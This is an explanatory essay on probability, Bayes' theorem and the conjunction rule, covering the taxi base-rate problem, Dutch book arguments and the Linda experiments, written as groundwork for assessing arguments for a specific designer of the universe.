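# The conjunction rule, base rates and arguments for a specific designer

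## Probability, evidence and Bayes' theorem

The conjunction rule is the law of probability that a claim with an added condition can never be more probable than the claim without it. People easily break the rule because a detailed story often feels more likely than a bare one. The rule matters for an argument in the philosophy of religion that starts from physics and concludes that a designer set up the universe. Believers usually have a specific designer in mind, and each claim they add about the designer's power, goodness or plans is a further condition. How much these conditions lower the probability, and whether evidence can make up for that, depends on elementary, almost undisputed mathematics that goes back to the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes.

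### Confidence as a number

A probability is a number from 0 to 1. It can measure the chance that a radium atom decays within a year, how strongly seismic data point to an earthquake, or how sure someone is that it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) treats these as three separate concepts, and philosophers disagree about whether one of them is basic. For questions about a designer, the useful concept is degree of confidence. We can't use a frequency, because nobody can run the universe many times and count how often it had a designer. Giving a claim a probability of 0 means ruling it out entirely, 1 means being certain of it, and 0.5 means that it seems as likely to be true as false.

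Confidence still has to obey rules, which are easiest to see if we treat a claim as a set of possibilities, called an event. A fair die can land in six ways. The event "even" is the set {2, 4, 6}, which holds three of the six possibilities, so its probability is 3/6. The events "odd", {1, 3, 5}, and "less than 4", {1, 2, 3}, also have probability 3/6 each. The event "odd or less than 4" is {1, 2, 3, 5}, so its probability is 4/6. Adding the two separate probabilities would give 1, because the sum counts 1 and 3 twice, so we have to subtract the extra 2/6.

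Sober (2015), in *The probabilistic turn*, represents the same idea with a square of area 1. Each point is one way the world might be, and a claim's probability is the area of the region where the claim is true. Where two regions overlap, both claims are true.

He also stresses that every probability rests on assumptions. The chance that the first card dealt is the ace of spades is 1/52 if the deck is standard and the deal is random, but 1 if all fifty-two cards are aces of spades. Two people may therefore calculate correctly and still give different probabilities for the same claim because they start from different assumptions.

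### Conditional probability

Evidence comes in through conditional probability, which is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. The notation is P(A | B), "the probability of A given B", and the definition is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as long as P(B) is greater than 0.

In Sober's square, P(A | B) is the fraction of the B region that also lies in A. Suppose a dealer deals one card and says it is red. Hearts make up 1/4 of the deck and red cards 1/2, so the probability of a heart given a red card is 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2. One can calculate P(A | B) by supposing that B is true, without believing it.

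The order of the two claims matters a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with mortality figures. Of the Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during that year. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of those died. So the probability that a random American died that year, given that he or she was at least 75, is 1.36/16.6, or about 8%. The probability that a random American was at least 75, given that he or she died that year, is 1.36/2.4, or about 57%. Both fractions have the same 1.36 million people as the numerator, but the first divides by everyone who was at least 75 and the second by everyone who died.

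In Sober's example, if noisy gremlins are bowling in the attic, the people downstairs very probably hear noise, but if people downstairs hear noise, it is very improbable that gremlins are bowling in the attic.

### Hypotheses and evidence

Call the claim under test the hypothesis, H, and the thing observed the evidence, E. A few terms now have exact meanings.

The prior probability of a hypothesis, P(H), is its probability before one takes the evidence in question into account. The posterior probability, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. "Likely" and "probable" mean the same thing in ordinary English, but in the technical sense a hypothesis can have a high likelihood and a low probability, as the gremlin hypothesis does.

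A base rate is how common something is in the relevant group, whereas a prior is somebody's starting confidence about one case. The base rate is the natural prior when the case is like a random draw from the group. For example, if 3% of a population have some condition and a doctor knows nothing else about a patient from that population, the natural prior that the patient has it is 3%.

Bayes' theorem connects these quantities, and the proof takes three lines. Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives two expressions for the same thing:

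P(H and E) = P(H | E) × P(E)

P(H and E) = P(E | H) × P(H)

The right-hand sides must therefore be equal, and dividing both by P(E) gives the theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The awkward term here is P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which requires an average over every way in which the evidence could have come about. It drops out when one compares two hypotheses. Write the theorem once for H1 and once for H2, divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

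P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = ( P(E | H1) / P(E | H2) ) × ( P(H1) / P(H2) )

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence given one hypothesis divided by its probability given the other.

*The Fine-Tuning Argument*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, gives the example of a jar that holds either 10 or 1,000 ping-pong balls, numbered from 1. The two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone draws a ball at random and it is number 3. The probability of that draw is 1/10 with 10 balls and 1/1,000 with 1,000 balls, so the likelihood ratio is 100 in favour of 10 balls. Since the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 100 to 1 in favour of 10 balls, which is a probability of 100/101, or about 99%. A bet that pays $50 if the jar holds 1,000 balls and loses $1 if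 it holds 10 would therefore lose about $0.50 on average.

If two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however well the evidence fits each hypothesis. The odds form also compares only the hypotheses we include. A noise in the attic strongly favours "noisy gremlins" over "silent gremlins", but squirrels may still be a far more probable cause. Odds of 100 to 1 mean a probability of about 99% only if the two hypotheses cover all the possibilities, as they do with the jar.

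### The taxi and the witness

The jar example started at even odds, so it did not show how much the prior can affect the result. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) uses an example in which the prior is far from even. A cab causes an accident at night and drives off. The city has two cab companies, Green with 85% of the cabs and Blue with 15%. A witness identifies the cab as Blue. When the court tests the witness under the conditions of that night, the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time and wrongly 20% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

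The usual answer is 80%. The correct one is about 41%, so the cab was more probably green, in spite of the witness.

In odds form the calculation is short. Before the witness speaks, the odds of blue against green are 15 to 85. If the cab was blue, the probability that the witness says "blue" is 0.8. If it was green, the probability that the witness says "blue" is 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, which is 4 in favour of blue. Multiplying,

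(0.8 / 0.2) × (15 / 85) = 12 / 17

The posterior odds are 12 to 17 for blue against green. There are only two companies, so the probability of blue is 12/(12 + 17), or about 0.41.

We can see where the 12 and the 17 come from by counting cabs, supposing that the city has exactly 100 and that each drives past the witness once in the same bad light.

| | Witness says "blue" | Witness says "green" | All cabs |
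|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cabs | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Green cabs | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The witness mistakes only one green cab in five for blue, but there are so many green cabs that this happens 17 times, more than the 12 times the witness correctly identifies a blue cab. The witness therefore says "blue" 29 times and is right in 12 of those cases.

The 80% is correct as the likelihood, which is the probability that the witness says "blue" given that the cab is blue. The court wants the probability that the cab is blue given that the witness says "blue". Like the 8% and the 57% in the mortality figures, the two are not interchangeable.

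The base rate enters the calculation only through the prior odds of 15 to 85, so its effect can be seen by changing those odds while keeping the witness's reliability fixed. With 50 blue cabs and 50 green ones, the probability that the cab was blue is 80%, so the popular answer is right for a city with two equal fleets. With 20 blue cabs out of 100, the probability is exactly one half, and with 5 it falls to about 17%. In the original city, had the same witness said "green", the probability of a green cab would be 68/71, or about 96%, because the testimony and the base rate would both favor green.

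The witness's testimony is still useful evidence. It raises the probability that the cab was blue from 15% to 41%, a large increase, but the probability remains below one half.

Using the fleet sizes as the prior assumes that every cab in the city was equally likely to be the guilty one. If Green's drivers were more reckless than Blue's, the fleet sizes would be the wrong base rate, since the relevant group is cabs that cause accidents. Tversky and Kahneman wrote a second version of the problem with this in mind, in which the companies are roughly equal in size and Green cabs are involved in 85% of the accidents. The prior odds are again 15 to 85, and the answer is again 41%. Whoever solves the problem has to choose the relevant group, because Bayes' theorem does not determine it.

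### Support that falls short of proof

Evidence can greatly raise a hypothesis's probability and still leave it improbable. Philosophers call the increase confirmation and distinguish it from the hypothesis's final probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a drug test that correctly identifies 95% of heroin users and 90% of non-users, in a population where 3% use heroin. If Joe, a random member of the population, tests positive, the probability that he uses heroin rises more than sevenfold, from 3% to about 23%, but he probably doesn't use it. Reporting only the increase or only the 23% would be accurate, but the two reports could leave opposite impressions.

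Several pieces of evidence can together make a hypothesis probable even when one alone doesn't. Sober gives the example of a patient, Susan, whose prior probability of tuberculosis is 1 in 1,000. A test comes out positive for 96% of people who have the disease and for 2% of people who don't, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 48. One positive result raises the odds from 1:999 to 48:999, a probability of just under 5%. A second multiplies the odds by 48 again, to 2,304:999, a probability of about 70%. Multiplying in this way is valid only if the two results are independent given whether Susan has the disease. If some quirk of her blood sets off the test every time, the second result adds almost nothing to the first.

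Because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, a prior of exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence, and a prior of exactly 1 stays at 1. Sober advises being very reluctant to use either number. This is standard advice among Bayesians, and it applies to committed atheists as much as to committed believers.

Disputes about Bayes' theorem concern the numbers that go into it. Bayesians think scientific reasoning consists of working out how probable hypotheses are given the evidence. Frequentists, whose methods dominated the sciences in the twentieth century, accept the theorem as mathematics but deny that most hypotheses have an objective prior probability to put into it. They accept a prior in the cab example, where the cabs can be counted, but object to one for a grand theory about the world, which may only reflect how sure somebody feels. A prior for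 a designer of the universe is an extreme case, because we can't examine a set of universes and count how many were designed.

The simplest design hypothesis is that some intelligent agent set up the universe, without specifying what the agent is like or what it wants. The evidence people now most often offer for it is fine-tuning, the finding that only a small part of the possible values of some physical constants and initial conditions would allow life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* uses the term without implying that there is a tuner. A divine designer is one proposed response to fine-tuning, along with luck, better physics and a multitude of other universes.

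## Why an added condition cannot raise a probability

A claim that "A and B" are both true is called a conjunction, and by the conjunction rule it cannot be more probable than A or B alone. The best-known case of people breaking this rule is the Linda problem, in which most participants judge a fictitious woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

A vase lies in pieces on a family's living-room floor, and nobody saw it break. A person or the cat may have broken it, or the shelf may have given way. A visitor who knows the household assigns a probability of 0.5 to "someone broke the vase", 0.3 to "the child broke it" and 0.15 to "the child broke it while playing ball". Each claim after the first adds a condition to the one before it.

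### Sets, products and bets

A claim can be treated as the set of possibilities in which it is true. On a die, "even" covers three faces, and "even and less than 4" covers only the 2. Adding a condition removes the possibilities that fail it and adds none, so the set can't grow. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the underlying principle the extension rule: a set of possibilities is at least as probable as any set it includes. The possibilities don't have to be equally probable, and the event doesn't have to be repeatable, so the rule also covers a one-time event such as a vase breaking. It also holds in several systems that depart from standard probability theory, such as belief functions and possibility theory.

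The same picture shows how much a condition costs. The possibilities in which A is true divide into those in which B is true as well and those in which B is false, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Adding B to A therefore lowers the probability by P(A and not B), the probability that A is true without B. For the visitor, adding "while playing ball" to "the child broke it" lowers the probability by 0.15, because the visitor assigns a probability of 0.15 to the child breaking the vase in some other way.

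A second proof uses the product rule, the same rearranged definition of conditional probability that led to Bayes' theorem:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

P(B | A) is a probability, so it is at most 1, and multiplying P(A) by it can't give a result larger than P(A). The conjunction is exactly as probable as A if B is certain given A, or if A has probability 0. Otherwise the conjunction is less probable than A.

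Many people learn the product rule as P(A) × P(B), which holds only if the two claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes no difference to the probability of the other. The conjunction rule does not require independence. In *The probabilistic turn*, Sober imagines a world in which half the coins have two heads and the other half have two tails. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. The probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. The probability of heads on both tosses is also 1/2, because a coin that lands heads once always will, and the probability of heads followed by tails is 0. With an ordinary coin, each of these two sequences would have a probability of 1/4. The connection between the tosses changes the probability of a sequence that starts with heads, but cannot raise it above 1/2, the probability of heads on the first toss.

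Both proofs assume that confidence behaves like a probability, and a person could reply that theirs doesn't have to. The argument from betting tries to answer this reply. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the claim on it is true and nothing otherwise. A ticket on A pays whenever a ticket on "A and B" pays, and it also pays when A is true and B is false. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point with rolls of a die that has green and red faces. The sequence red-green-red-red-red must turn up whenever green-red-green-red-red-red does, because it is the longer sequence without the first roll. A bet on the shorter sequence can also win when a bet on the longer one loses.

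Turning degrees of confidence into prices gives a stronger result. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the traditional assumption that a person whose confidence in a claim is x would pay up to £x for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true, and would sell such a ticket for £x or more. Suppose a second visitor, Tom, gives 0.3 to "the child broke it" but 0.4 to "the child broke it while playing ball". A bookmaker can sell him a ticket on the detailed claim for 40p and buy one from him on the plain claim for 30p, which leaves Tom 10p down before anyone finds out what happened.

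| What happened | Tom collects | Tom pays out | Tom's total, with the 10p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child broke it, playing ball | £1 | £1 | −£0.10 |
| The child broke it in another way | £0 | £1 | −£1.10 |
| The child did not break it | £0 | £0 | −£0.10 |

Tom loses in every case. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that if someone's betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. A converse theorem, with some restrictions on the bets, states that no such set exists if the prices obey those laws.

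Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. Tom can refuse to bet, and he would be certain to gain if the bookmaker took the other side of both bets. People also don't value money in proportion to its amount, since a second million pounds makes less difference than the first. Partly for this reason, the textbook ends by rejecting the assumption that confidence is a betting price. These objections have most force against the exact prices, and the comparison of tickets doesn't depend on prices. The ticket on A pays at least as much as the ticket on "A and B" whatever happened to the vase, so anyone who prefers more money to less has no reason to pay extra for the detailed one.

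### A chain of conditions

The product rule extends to any number of conditions, as long as we take each one on the supposition that all the earlier ones are true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The visitor's figures fit this pattern. The probability that someone broke the vase is 0.5. If someone did, the probability that it was the child is 0.6, and if it was the child, the probability that the child was playing ball is 0.5. The probability that all three are true is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

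Suppose the visitor now adds details to the story. The child was indoors because of the rain, the ball was a tennis ball, the child threw it rather than kicked it, it bounced off the wall first, a friend was in the room, the friend had suggested the game, and neither of them meant any harm. If each of these seven conditions is 90% probable given everything before it, the full story is only about 48% as probable as the original one, because 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.48. The probability falls from 0.15 to about 0.07. If each condition were 99% probable given the earlier ones, the full story would be about 93% as probable as the original. If each were 50% probable, it would be less than 1% as probable. The probability of each condition given the earlier ones therefore matters at least as much as the number of conditions.

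This calculation is easy to get wrong, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, calls the usual mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of the six, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%. That gap is better evidence of a bad forecast than Trump's success alone, because outcomes with a probability of 2% do sometimes happen. A candidate who has already won several contests is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later stages should have had much higher probabilities given the earlier ones.

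Yudkowsky also objects that there may be several routes to an outcome, and the product gives the probability of only one of them. He adds that people avoid numbers close to 0 or 1, so a sceptic who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. He cites Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps going right, and that the method is probably good in general. The two men agree on the formula but disagree about how well people estimate the probabilities in it.

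Sober's coins show how large the error can be. The probability that a randomly chosen coin from that world lands heads ten times in a row is 1/2. Multiplying ten factors of 1/2 gives less than one in a thousand, because it treats the tosses as independent although the first determines the other nine. The seven details about the vase may overlap in the same way. If children in that house only play ball indoors when it rains, adding "because of the rain" to "playing ball" does not lower the probability.

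### Adding up the versions

A general claim is as probable as all its specific versions added together, provided that no two of them can both be true and that the list leaves none out. As Tversky and Kahneman point out, the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried is the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. The visitor might divide up the vase like this:

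| How the vase broke | Probability |
|---|---|
| The child, playing ball | 0.15 |
| The child, in another way | 0.15 |
| The mother | 0.10 |
| The father | 0.06 |
| A guest | 0.04 |
| **Someone broke it (total)** | **0.50** |
| The cat | 0.30 |
| No person or animal | 0.20 |

The visitor thinks the probability that someone broke the vase is 0.5, although no single version on the list has a probability above 0.15. We can think that someone probably did something without thinking that any particular person probably did it.

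The general claim can also be true even if its most probable version is false. If the child turns out to have been at school, the first two rows drop out and the remaining probabilities add up to 0.7. The mother, the father and the guest account for 0.2 of that, so the probability that someone broke the vase is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, down from 50%.

### Nested claims and rival claims

Two claims are nested if one entails the other, as "the child broke it" entails "someone broke it". They are rivals if they can't both be true. The conjunction rule ranks only nested claims. Jeffrey's *Probability Primer* uses the example of past life on Mars, where intelligent creatures seem much less likely than life that may have been very simple. If we compare intelligent life with life of any kind, the claims are nested, so the rule shows that intelligent life can't be more probable, even if we know nothing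 about Mars. It doesn't show that the gap is large.

We can't compare two rival explanations by counting their conditions, because each leaves out possibilities that the other includes. "The child broke it while playing ball" contains more conditions than "the father broke it", but the visitor gives the first a probability of 0.15 and the second 0.06. We need prior probabilities for both and, once there is evidence, likelihoods as well.

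People can slip from comparing "A and B" with A to comparing it with "A and not B" without noticing. Sober divides Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, into a "razor of silence" and a "razor of denial", names also used in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Someone who applies the razor of silence asserts A and takes no position on B, which Velasco likens to agnosticism in a review of Sober's book. Someone who applies the razor of denial asserts "A and not B". The conjunction rule supports silence, since A is at least as probable as "A and B". It does not support denial, because "A and not B" also adds a condition to A. In the visitor's table, "the child, playing ball" and "the child, in another way" are equally probable.

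Simplicity is a poor guide to which of two claims has the extra condition. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that simpler theories are often less probable than more complex ones. "The planet's orbit is a circle" is a simpler theory than "the planet's orbit is an ellipse", but it can't be more probable, because every circle is an ellipse. Length is also a poor guide. "The child broke the vase, so someone broke it, and it is no longer in one piece" makes the same claim as "the child broke the vase" and has the same probability of 0.3. Adding a condition that the rest of a claim already entails doesn't change its probability.

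### "Given", new evidence and likelihoods

The conjunction rule applies to "A and B", which people easily confuse with "A given B". Suppose the visitor thinks there is a 20% probability that the child was playing ball in the living room, whether or not the vase broke. The probability that the child broke the vase, given that the child was playing ball, is then 0.15/0.20, or 75%. This is far above the 30% for "the child broke it", but it doesn't violate the rule because it assumes that the child was playing ball. The probability that the child was playing ball and broke the vase is still 15%.

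Both claims also have to be judged on the same evidence. Say the visitor looks more closely and finds a ball among the pieces. The probability of finding one there is 0.6 if the child broke the vase while playing ball, and 0.03 on every other account. Bayes' theorem gives these results:

| Claim | Before finding the ball | After finding the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Someone broke it | 50% | 87% |
| The child broke it | 30% | 82% |
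| The child broke it while playing ball | 15% | 78% |

The detailed claim now has a probability of 78%, well above the plainer claim's earlier 30%. But the ball is also evidence for the plainer claim, whose probability has risen to 82%. The rule holds within each column and seems to fail only when probabilities from different columns are compared.

The conjunction rule doesn't restrict likelihoods. If we suppose only that the child broke the vase, a game of ball is as probable as not, so the probability of a ball among the pieces is the average of 0.6 and 0.03, or about 0.32. If we also suppose that the child was playing ball, that probability is 0.6. The added condition nearly doubles the likelihood, which is possible because both figures are probabilities of the same evidence under different suppositions.

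## The Linda experiments and their variants

Most people accept the conjunction rule in the abstract. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman examined whether people also follow it when they judge a particular person, patient or event. More than 3,000 people took part in their experiments, the best known of which is the Linda problem.

### Eight statements about Linda

Participants read that Linda is 31, single, bright and outspoken, and that at university she majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went to anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her present life from most to least probable: she teaches in an elementary school, works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes, is active in the feminist movement, is a psychiatric social worker, belongs to the League of Women Voters, is a bank teller, sells insurance,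 and is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote the sketch to fit a feminist well and a bank teller badly. The last statement, that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist, entails "Linda is a bank teller", so by the conjunction rule it cannot be the more probable of the two, whatever anyone thinks of Linda. A companion problem with the same structure describes Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative and rather lifeless, and its list includes "accountant", "plays jazz for a hobby" and "accountant who plays jazz for a hobby".

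Across the two problems, 88% of participants ranked the conjunction above its less fitting part. For Linda, the figure was 89% among undergraduates with no background in statistics and 85% among Stanford doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics, though there were only 32 of them. Someone who ranked the statements at random would break the rule half the time, so the errors were systematic. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance. They had a separate group of 88 students rank the statements by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each class, and the average order was almost the same as the order by probability (a correlation of 0.98).

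A list of eight statements can hide the connection between two of them, so Tversky and Kahneman distinguished three kinds of test. In an indirect test, one group judges "bank teller" and another judges "feminist bank teller". In a subtle test, such as the ranking of eight statements, each person judges both claims, but nothing points out that one includes the other. In a transparent test, the question puts the claims side by side or spells out the connection.

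Tversky and Kahneman expected people to do better in the subtle test than in the indirect one, because anyone who saw "bank teller" twice on a list could notice the repetition and apply the conjunction rule. But undergraduates who took the subtle test gave "feminist bank teller" an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" an average rank of 4.4, and the averages were identical when separate groups ranked the two. Tversky and Kahneman use the term "conjunction fallacy" only when the same person has compared both claims, because no one in an indirect test has contradicted themselves.

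### Making the connection obvious

Tversky and Kahneman described their next experiments as "increasingly desperate" attempts to get people to obey the conjunction rule. All of them kept the sketch of Linda.

| Task | Participants | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
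| Rate each, with the plain claim reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose one of the two to bet on, for a prize of $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

The first two results are the strongest evidence that the participants reasoned badly, since about five in six preferred the impossible order with only two statements to compare. The betting result is weaker. People who chose their bet by tossing a coin would have broken the rule 50% of the time, and with 60 participants, 56% is hardly distinguishable from that. The result shows that many people missed the better bet, but not that most people preferred the worse one.

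The "whether or not" version is true in exactly the same cases as "Linda is a bank teller", but it got a higher rating. When separate groups rated the statements, the plain version averaged 3.3, the "whether or not" version 3.9 and "feminist bank teller" 4.5. Mentioning feminism raised the rating even when the sentence left open whether Linda was a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman also asked 58 students which of two arguments was more convincing. The correct argument was that "bank teller" is more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and Linda could be one of the tellers who aren't feminists. The incorrect argument was that "feminist bank teller" is more likely because Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Sixty-five percent of the students found the incorrect argument more convincing. In interviews afterwards, most participants without statistical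 training didn't try to defend their answers. One who accepted the rule explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

When Tversky and Kahneman removed the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the conjunction as less probable than either of its parts. So people can apply the rule to bank tellers and feminists, but they stop applying it when they are given the sketch.

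Later experiments with the sketch have found the same error, but usually at lower rates. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-statement version to 361 students in California. Some answered alone, while others could discuss the question in pairs or trios before answering individually. The experimenters also told some participants that there was a correct answer and that it would earn them $4.

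| | No reward for the right answer | $4 for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% wrong | 33% wrong |
| In pairs | 48% wrong | 13% wrong |
| In trios | 26% wrong | 10% wrong |

If one person who saw the rule always convinced the other two, trios without a reward would have gone wrong about 20% of the time, so the discussions helped a little less than they could have. Charness and colleagues conclude that the conjunction fallacy is no serious concern for economics, where decisions usually involve money and advice. That may be right for decisions like buying a house, but it is less reassuring for beliefs that people form alone and without a reward for being correct. The $4 condition also combined the reward with telling people that the question had a correct answer, which invites them to treat it as a puzzle.

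Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, asked British psychology students to rate the statements about Linda from 0 to 100. In one group of 82 students, 37% broke the rule, and in another of 130, 45% did. Both rates are much lower than in 1983. The second group had first rated the same statements knowing only Linda's name, and 19% made the error that time, so the sketch more than doubled the share of students who broke the rule.

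### Doctors, tennis and dice

Because the Linda sketch invites a stereotype and the participants were not experts on Linda, Tversky and Kahneman also gave 103 internists medical problems of the same form. In one, a 55-year-old woman has a blood clot in the lung ten days after a gallbladder operation. The doctors ranked several symptoms by the probability that she would have them. The list included "partial paralysis" and "shortness of breath and partial paralysis". Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, while shortness of breath is typical.

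On average, 91% of the doctors ranked the pair of symptoms above the unusual symptom alone, and the figure was at least 73% in each of the five problems. The instructions had reminded them that a patient could have more than one of the conditions. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the doctors how they had understood a single symptom on the list, 60 said they took it to be one of the patient's symptoms and not the only one. In a separate discussion with 24 physicians who had made the same mistake, most were surprised and dismayed.

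Doctors have not become much better at this. In *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, 68.6% of the residents broke the rule on a clinical problem. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, studied outcomes that depend on two steps. A baby whose brow comes first during labour has to move into a better position and then be delivered successfully from it. A biopsy finds lung cancer only if the nodule is cancerous and the biopsy detects it. Of 215 doctors, 78% judged the whole sequence at least as likely as one of its steps. This count includes ties, so it is stricter than the 1983 one. Only one doctor gave a figure equal to the product of the two steps' probabilities. The researchers began the study after a case in which doctors had misjudged such probabilities when advising a patient,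 whose child died of injuries from a prolonged labour.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested a sports forecast. In October 1980, a few months after Björn Borg had won Wimbledon for the fifth time, they asked 93 people to imagine that he would reach the 1981 final and to rank four outcomes by probability. 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the first set", although the second statement covers both the cases in which he goes on to win the match and those in which he goes on to lose it. To check that people read the statements this way, the researchers gave 56 other students sequences of won and lost sets and asked which statements each sequence made true. Nearly all of them answered correctly.

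The word "probable" might mislead participants, so one experiment left it out and offered money. The experimenter rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and participants won $25 if the sequence they had chosen appeared among the rolls. The main choice was between red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. Starting from any given roll, the shorter sequence has a probability of 2/243 and the longer one 4/729, two thirds as much. But the longer sequence has a larger share of green, the more common colour, so it looks more typical of the die.

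Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, compared with 62% of those who only imagined the bet. The money made little difference, unlike the $4 in the later Linda experiment. The payoff depended on the rolls of the die, and nobody told the students that one of the choices was a mistake. Students did better when they saw the reasoning written out. Of 88 who read an argument for each sequence, 76% accepted the correct one, whereas most of the students who read the two arguments about Linda chose the wrong one.

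Marshall and Meins found that people made conjunction errors even when the question stated the chances. One player draws a chip from a bag in which a quarter of the chips have the winning colour. The opposing team has two players, one whose bag has the same mix and one whose bag has three quarters winning chips, and both must draw the winning colour. The single player's chance is 25% and the team's is 19%, but 60% of adults in one group and 55% in another rated the team more likely to win. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues found that people who watched videos of physical scenes also gave a combination of two events a higher probability than one of the events alone.

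### A cause makes an outcome seem likelier

In Linda's case, the added detail fits the person but has no particular connection with working in a bank. Tversky and Kahneman also studied details that would help to explain the event itself. They told 115 students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second answer, although the men who meet that description are only some of those who meet the first.

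To test whether the link between age and heart attacks caused the errors, they gave another 90 students a version without that link. The first claim was again about Mr F.'s heart attacks alone, but the second added that Mr G., an unrelated man from the same survey, was over 55. The added condition was as probable as before, since Mr G. came from the same population, but it no longer helped to explain Mr F.'s heart attack. The error rate fell to 29%. In *Causal conjunction fallacies*, Crisp-Bright and Feeney later confirmed that people break the rule more often when the two events have a strong causal connection than a weak one.

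People sometimes judge a detailed claim more probable than either of its parts. In one problem, Peter, a college runner, has a best time this season of 4:06 for the mile. Of 96 Stanford students, 48% ranked his running the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finishing in under four minutes as more probable than either of those two events. But no student ranked "under four minutes" above "under 4:06". The students respected the nesting when both claims were points on one scale, which makes it easy to see.

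Forecasts of world events showed the same effect in an indirect test. In April 1982, some students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the probability of a California earthquake that would cause a flood with the same number of deaths. The average was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. (These are geometric means, which keep a few large estimates from swamping many small ones.)

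That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high, for both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Another pair of questions produced a smaller gap. The average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% for that fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The researchers suggested that people who read about a fall in consumption think of high prices anyway, so mentioning the prices adds less.

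### The employer with a motive

The experiment closest to claims about a designer involves an agent, an act and a purpose. Participants read about John P., a meek man of 42 with a wife and two children. His neighbours find him mild-mannered but somewhat secretive. He owns an import-export company in New York and often travels to Europe and the Far East. He once received a suspended sentence and a large fine for smuggling precious stones and metals, including uranium, and the police are now investigating him.

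A total of 171 students ranked four possible conclusions of the investigation. Three were the same for everyone: Mr P. is a child molester, he is involved in espionage and the sale of secret documents, and he is a drug addict. For 86 of the students, the fourth was that he killed one of his employees. For the other 85, it was that he killed one of his employees "to prevent him from talking to the police". Both groups read in the instructions a reminder that other conclusions were possible and that more than one could be true.

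The killing with a motive got an average rank of 2.90 and the plain killing 3.17, where 1 is the most probable. Drug addiction was on both lists, and 50% of the students who saw the killing with a motive ranked the killing above drug addiction, compared with 23% of those who saw the plain killing.

By the conjunction rule, adding the motive can only lower the probability. The statement that Mr P. killed an employee covers killing out of revenge or in self-defence as well as killing to silence a witness.

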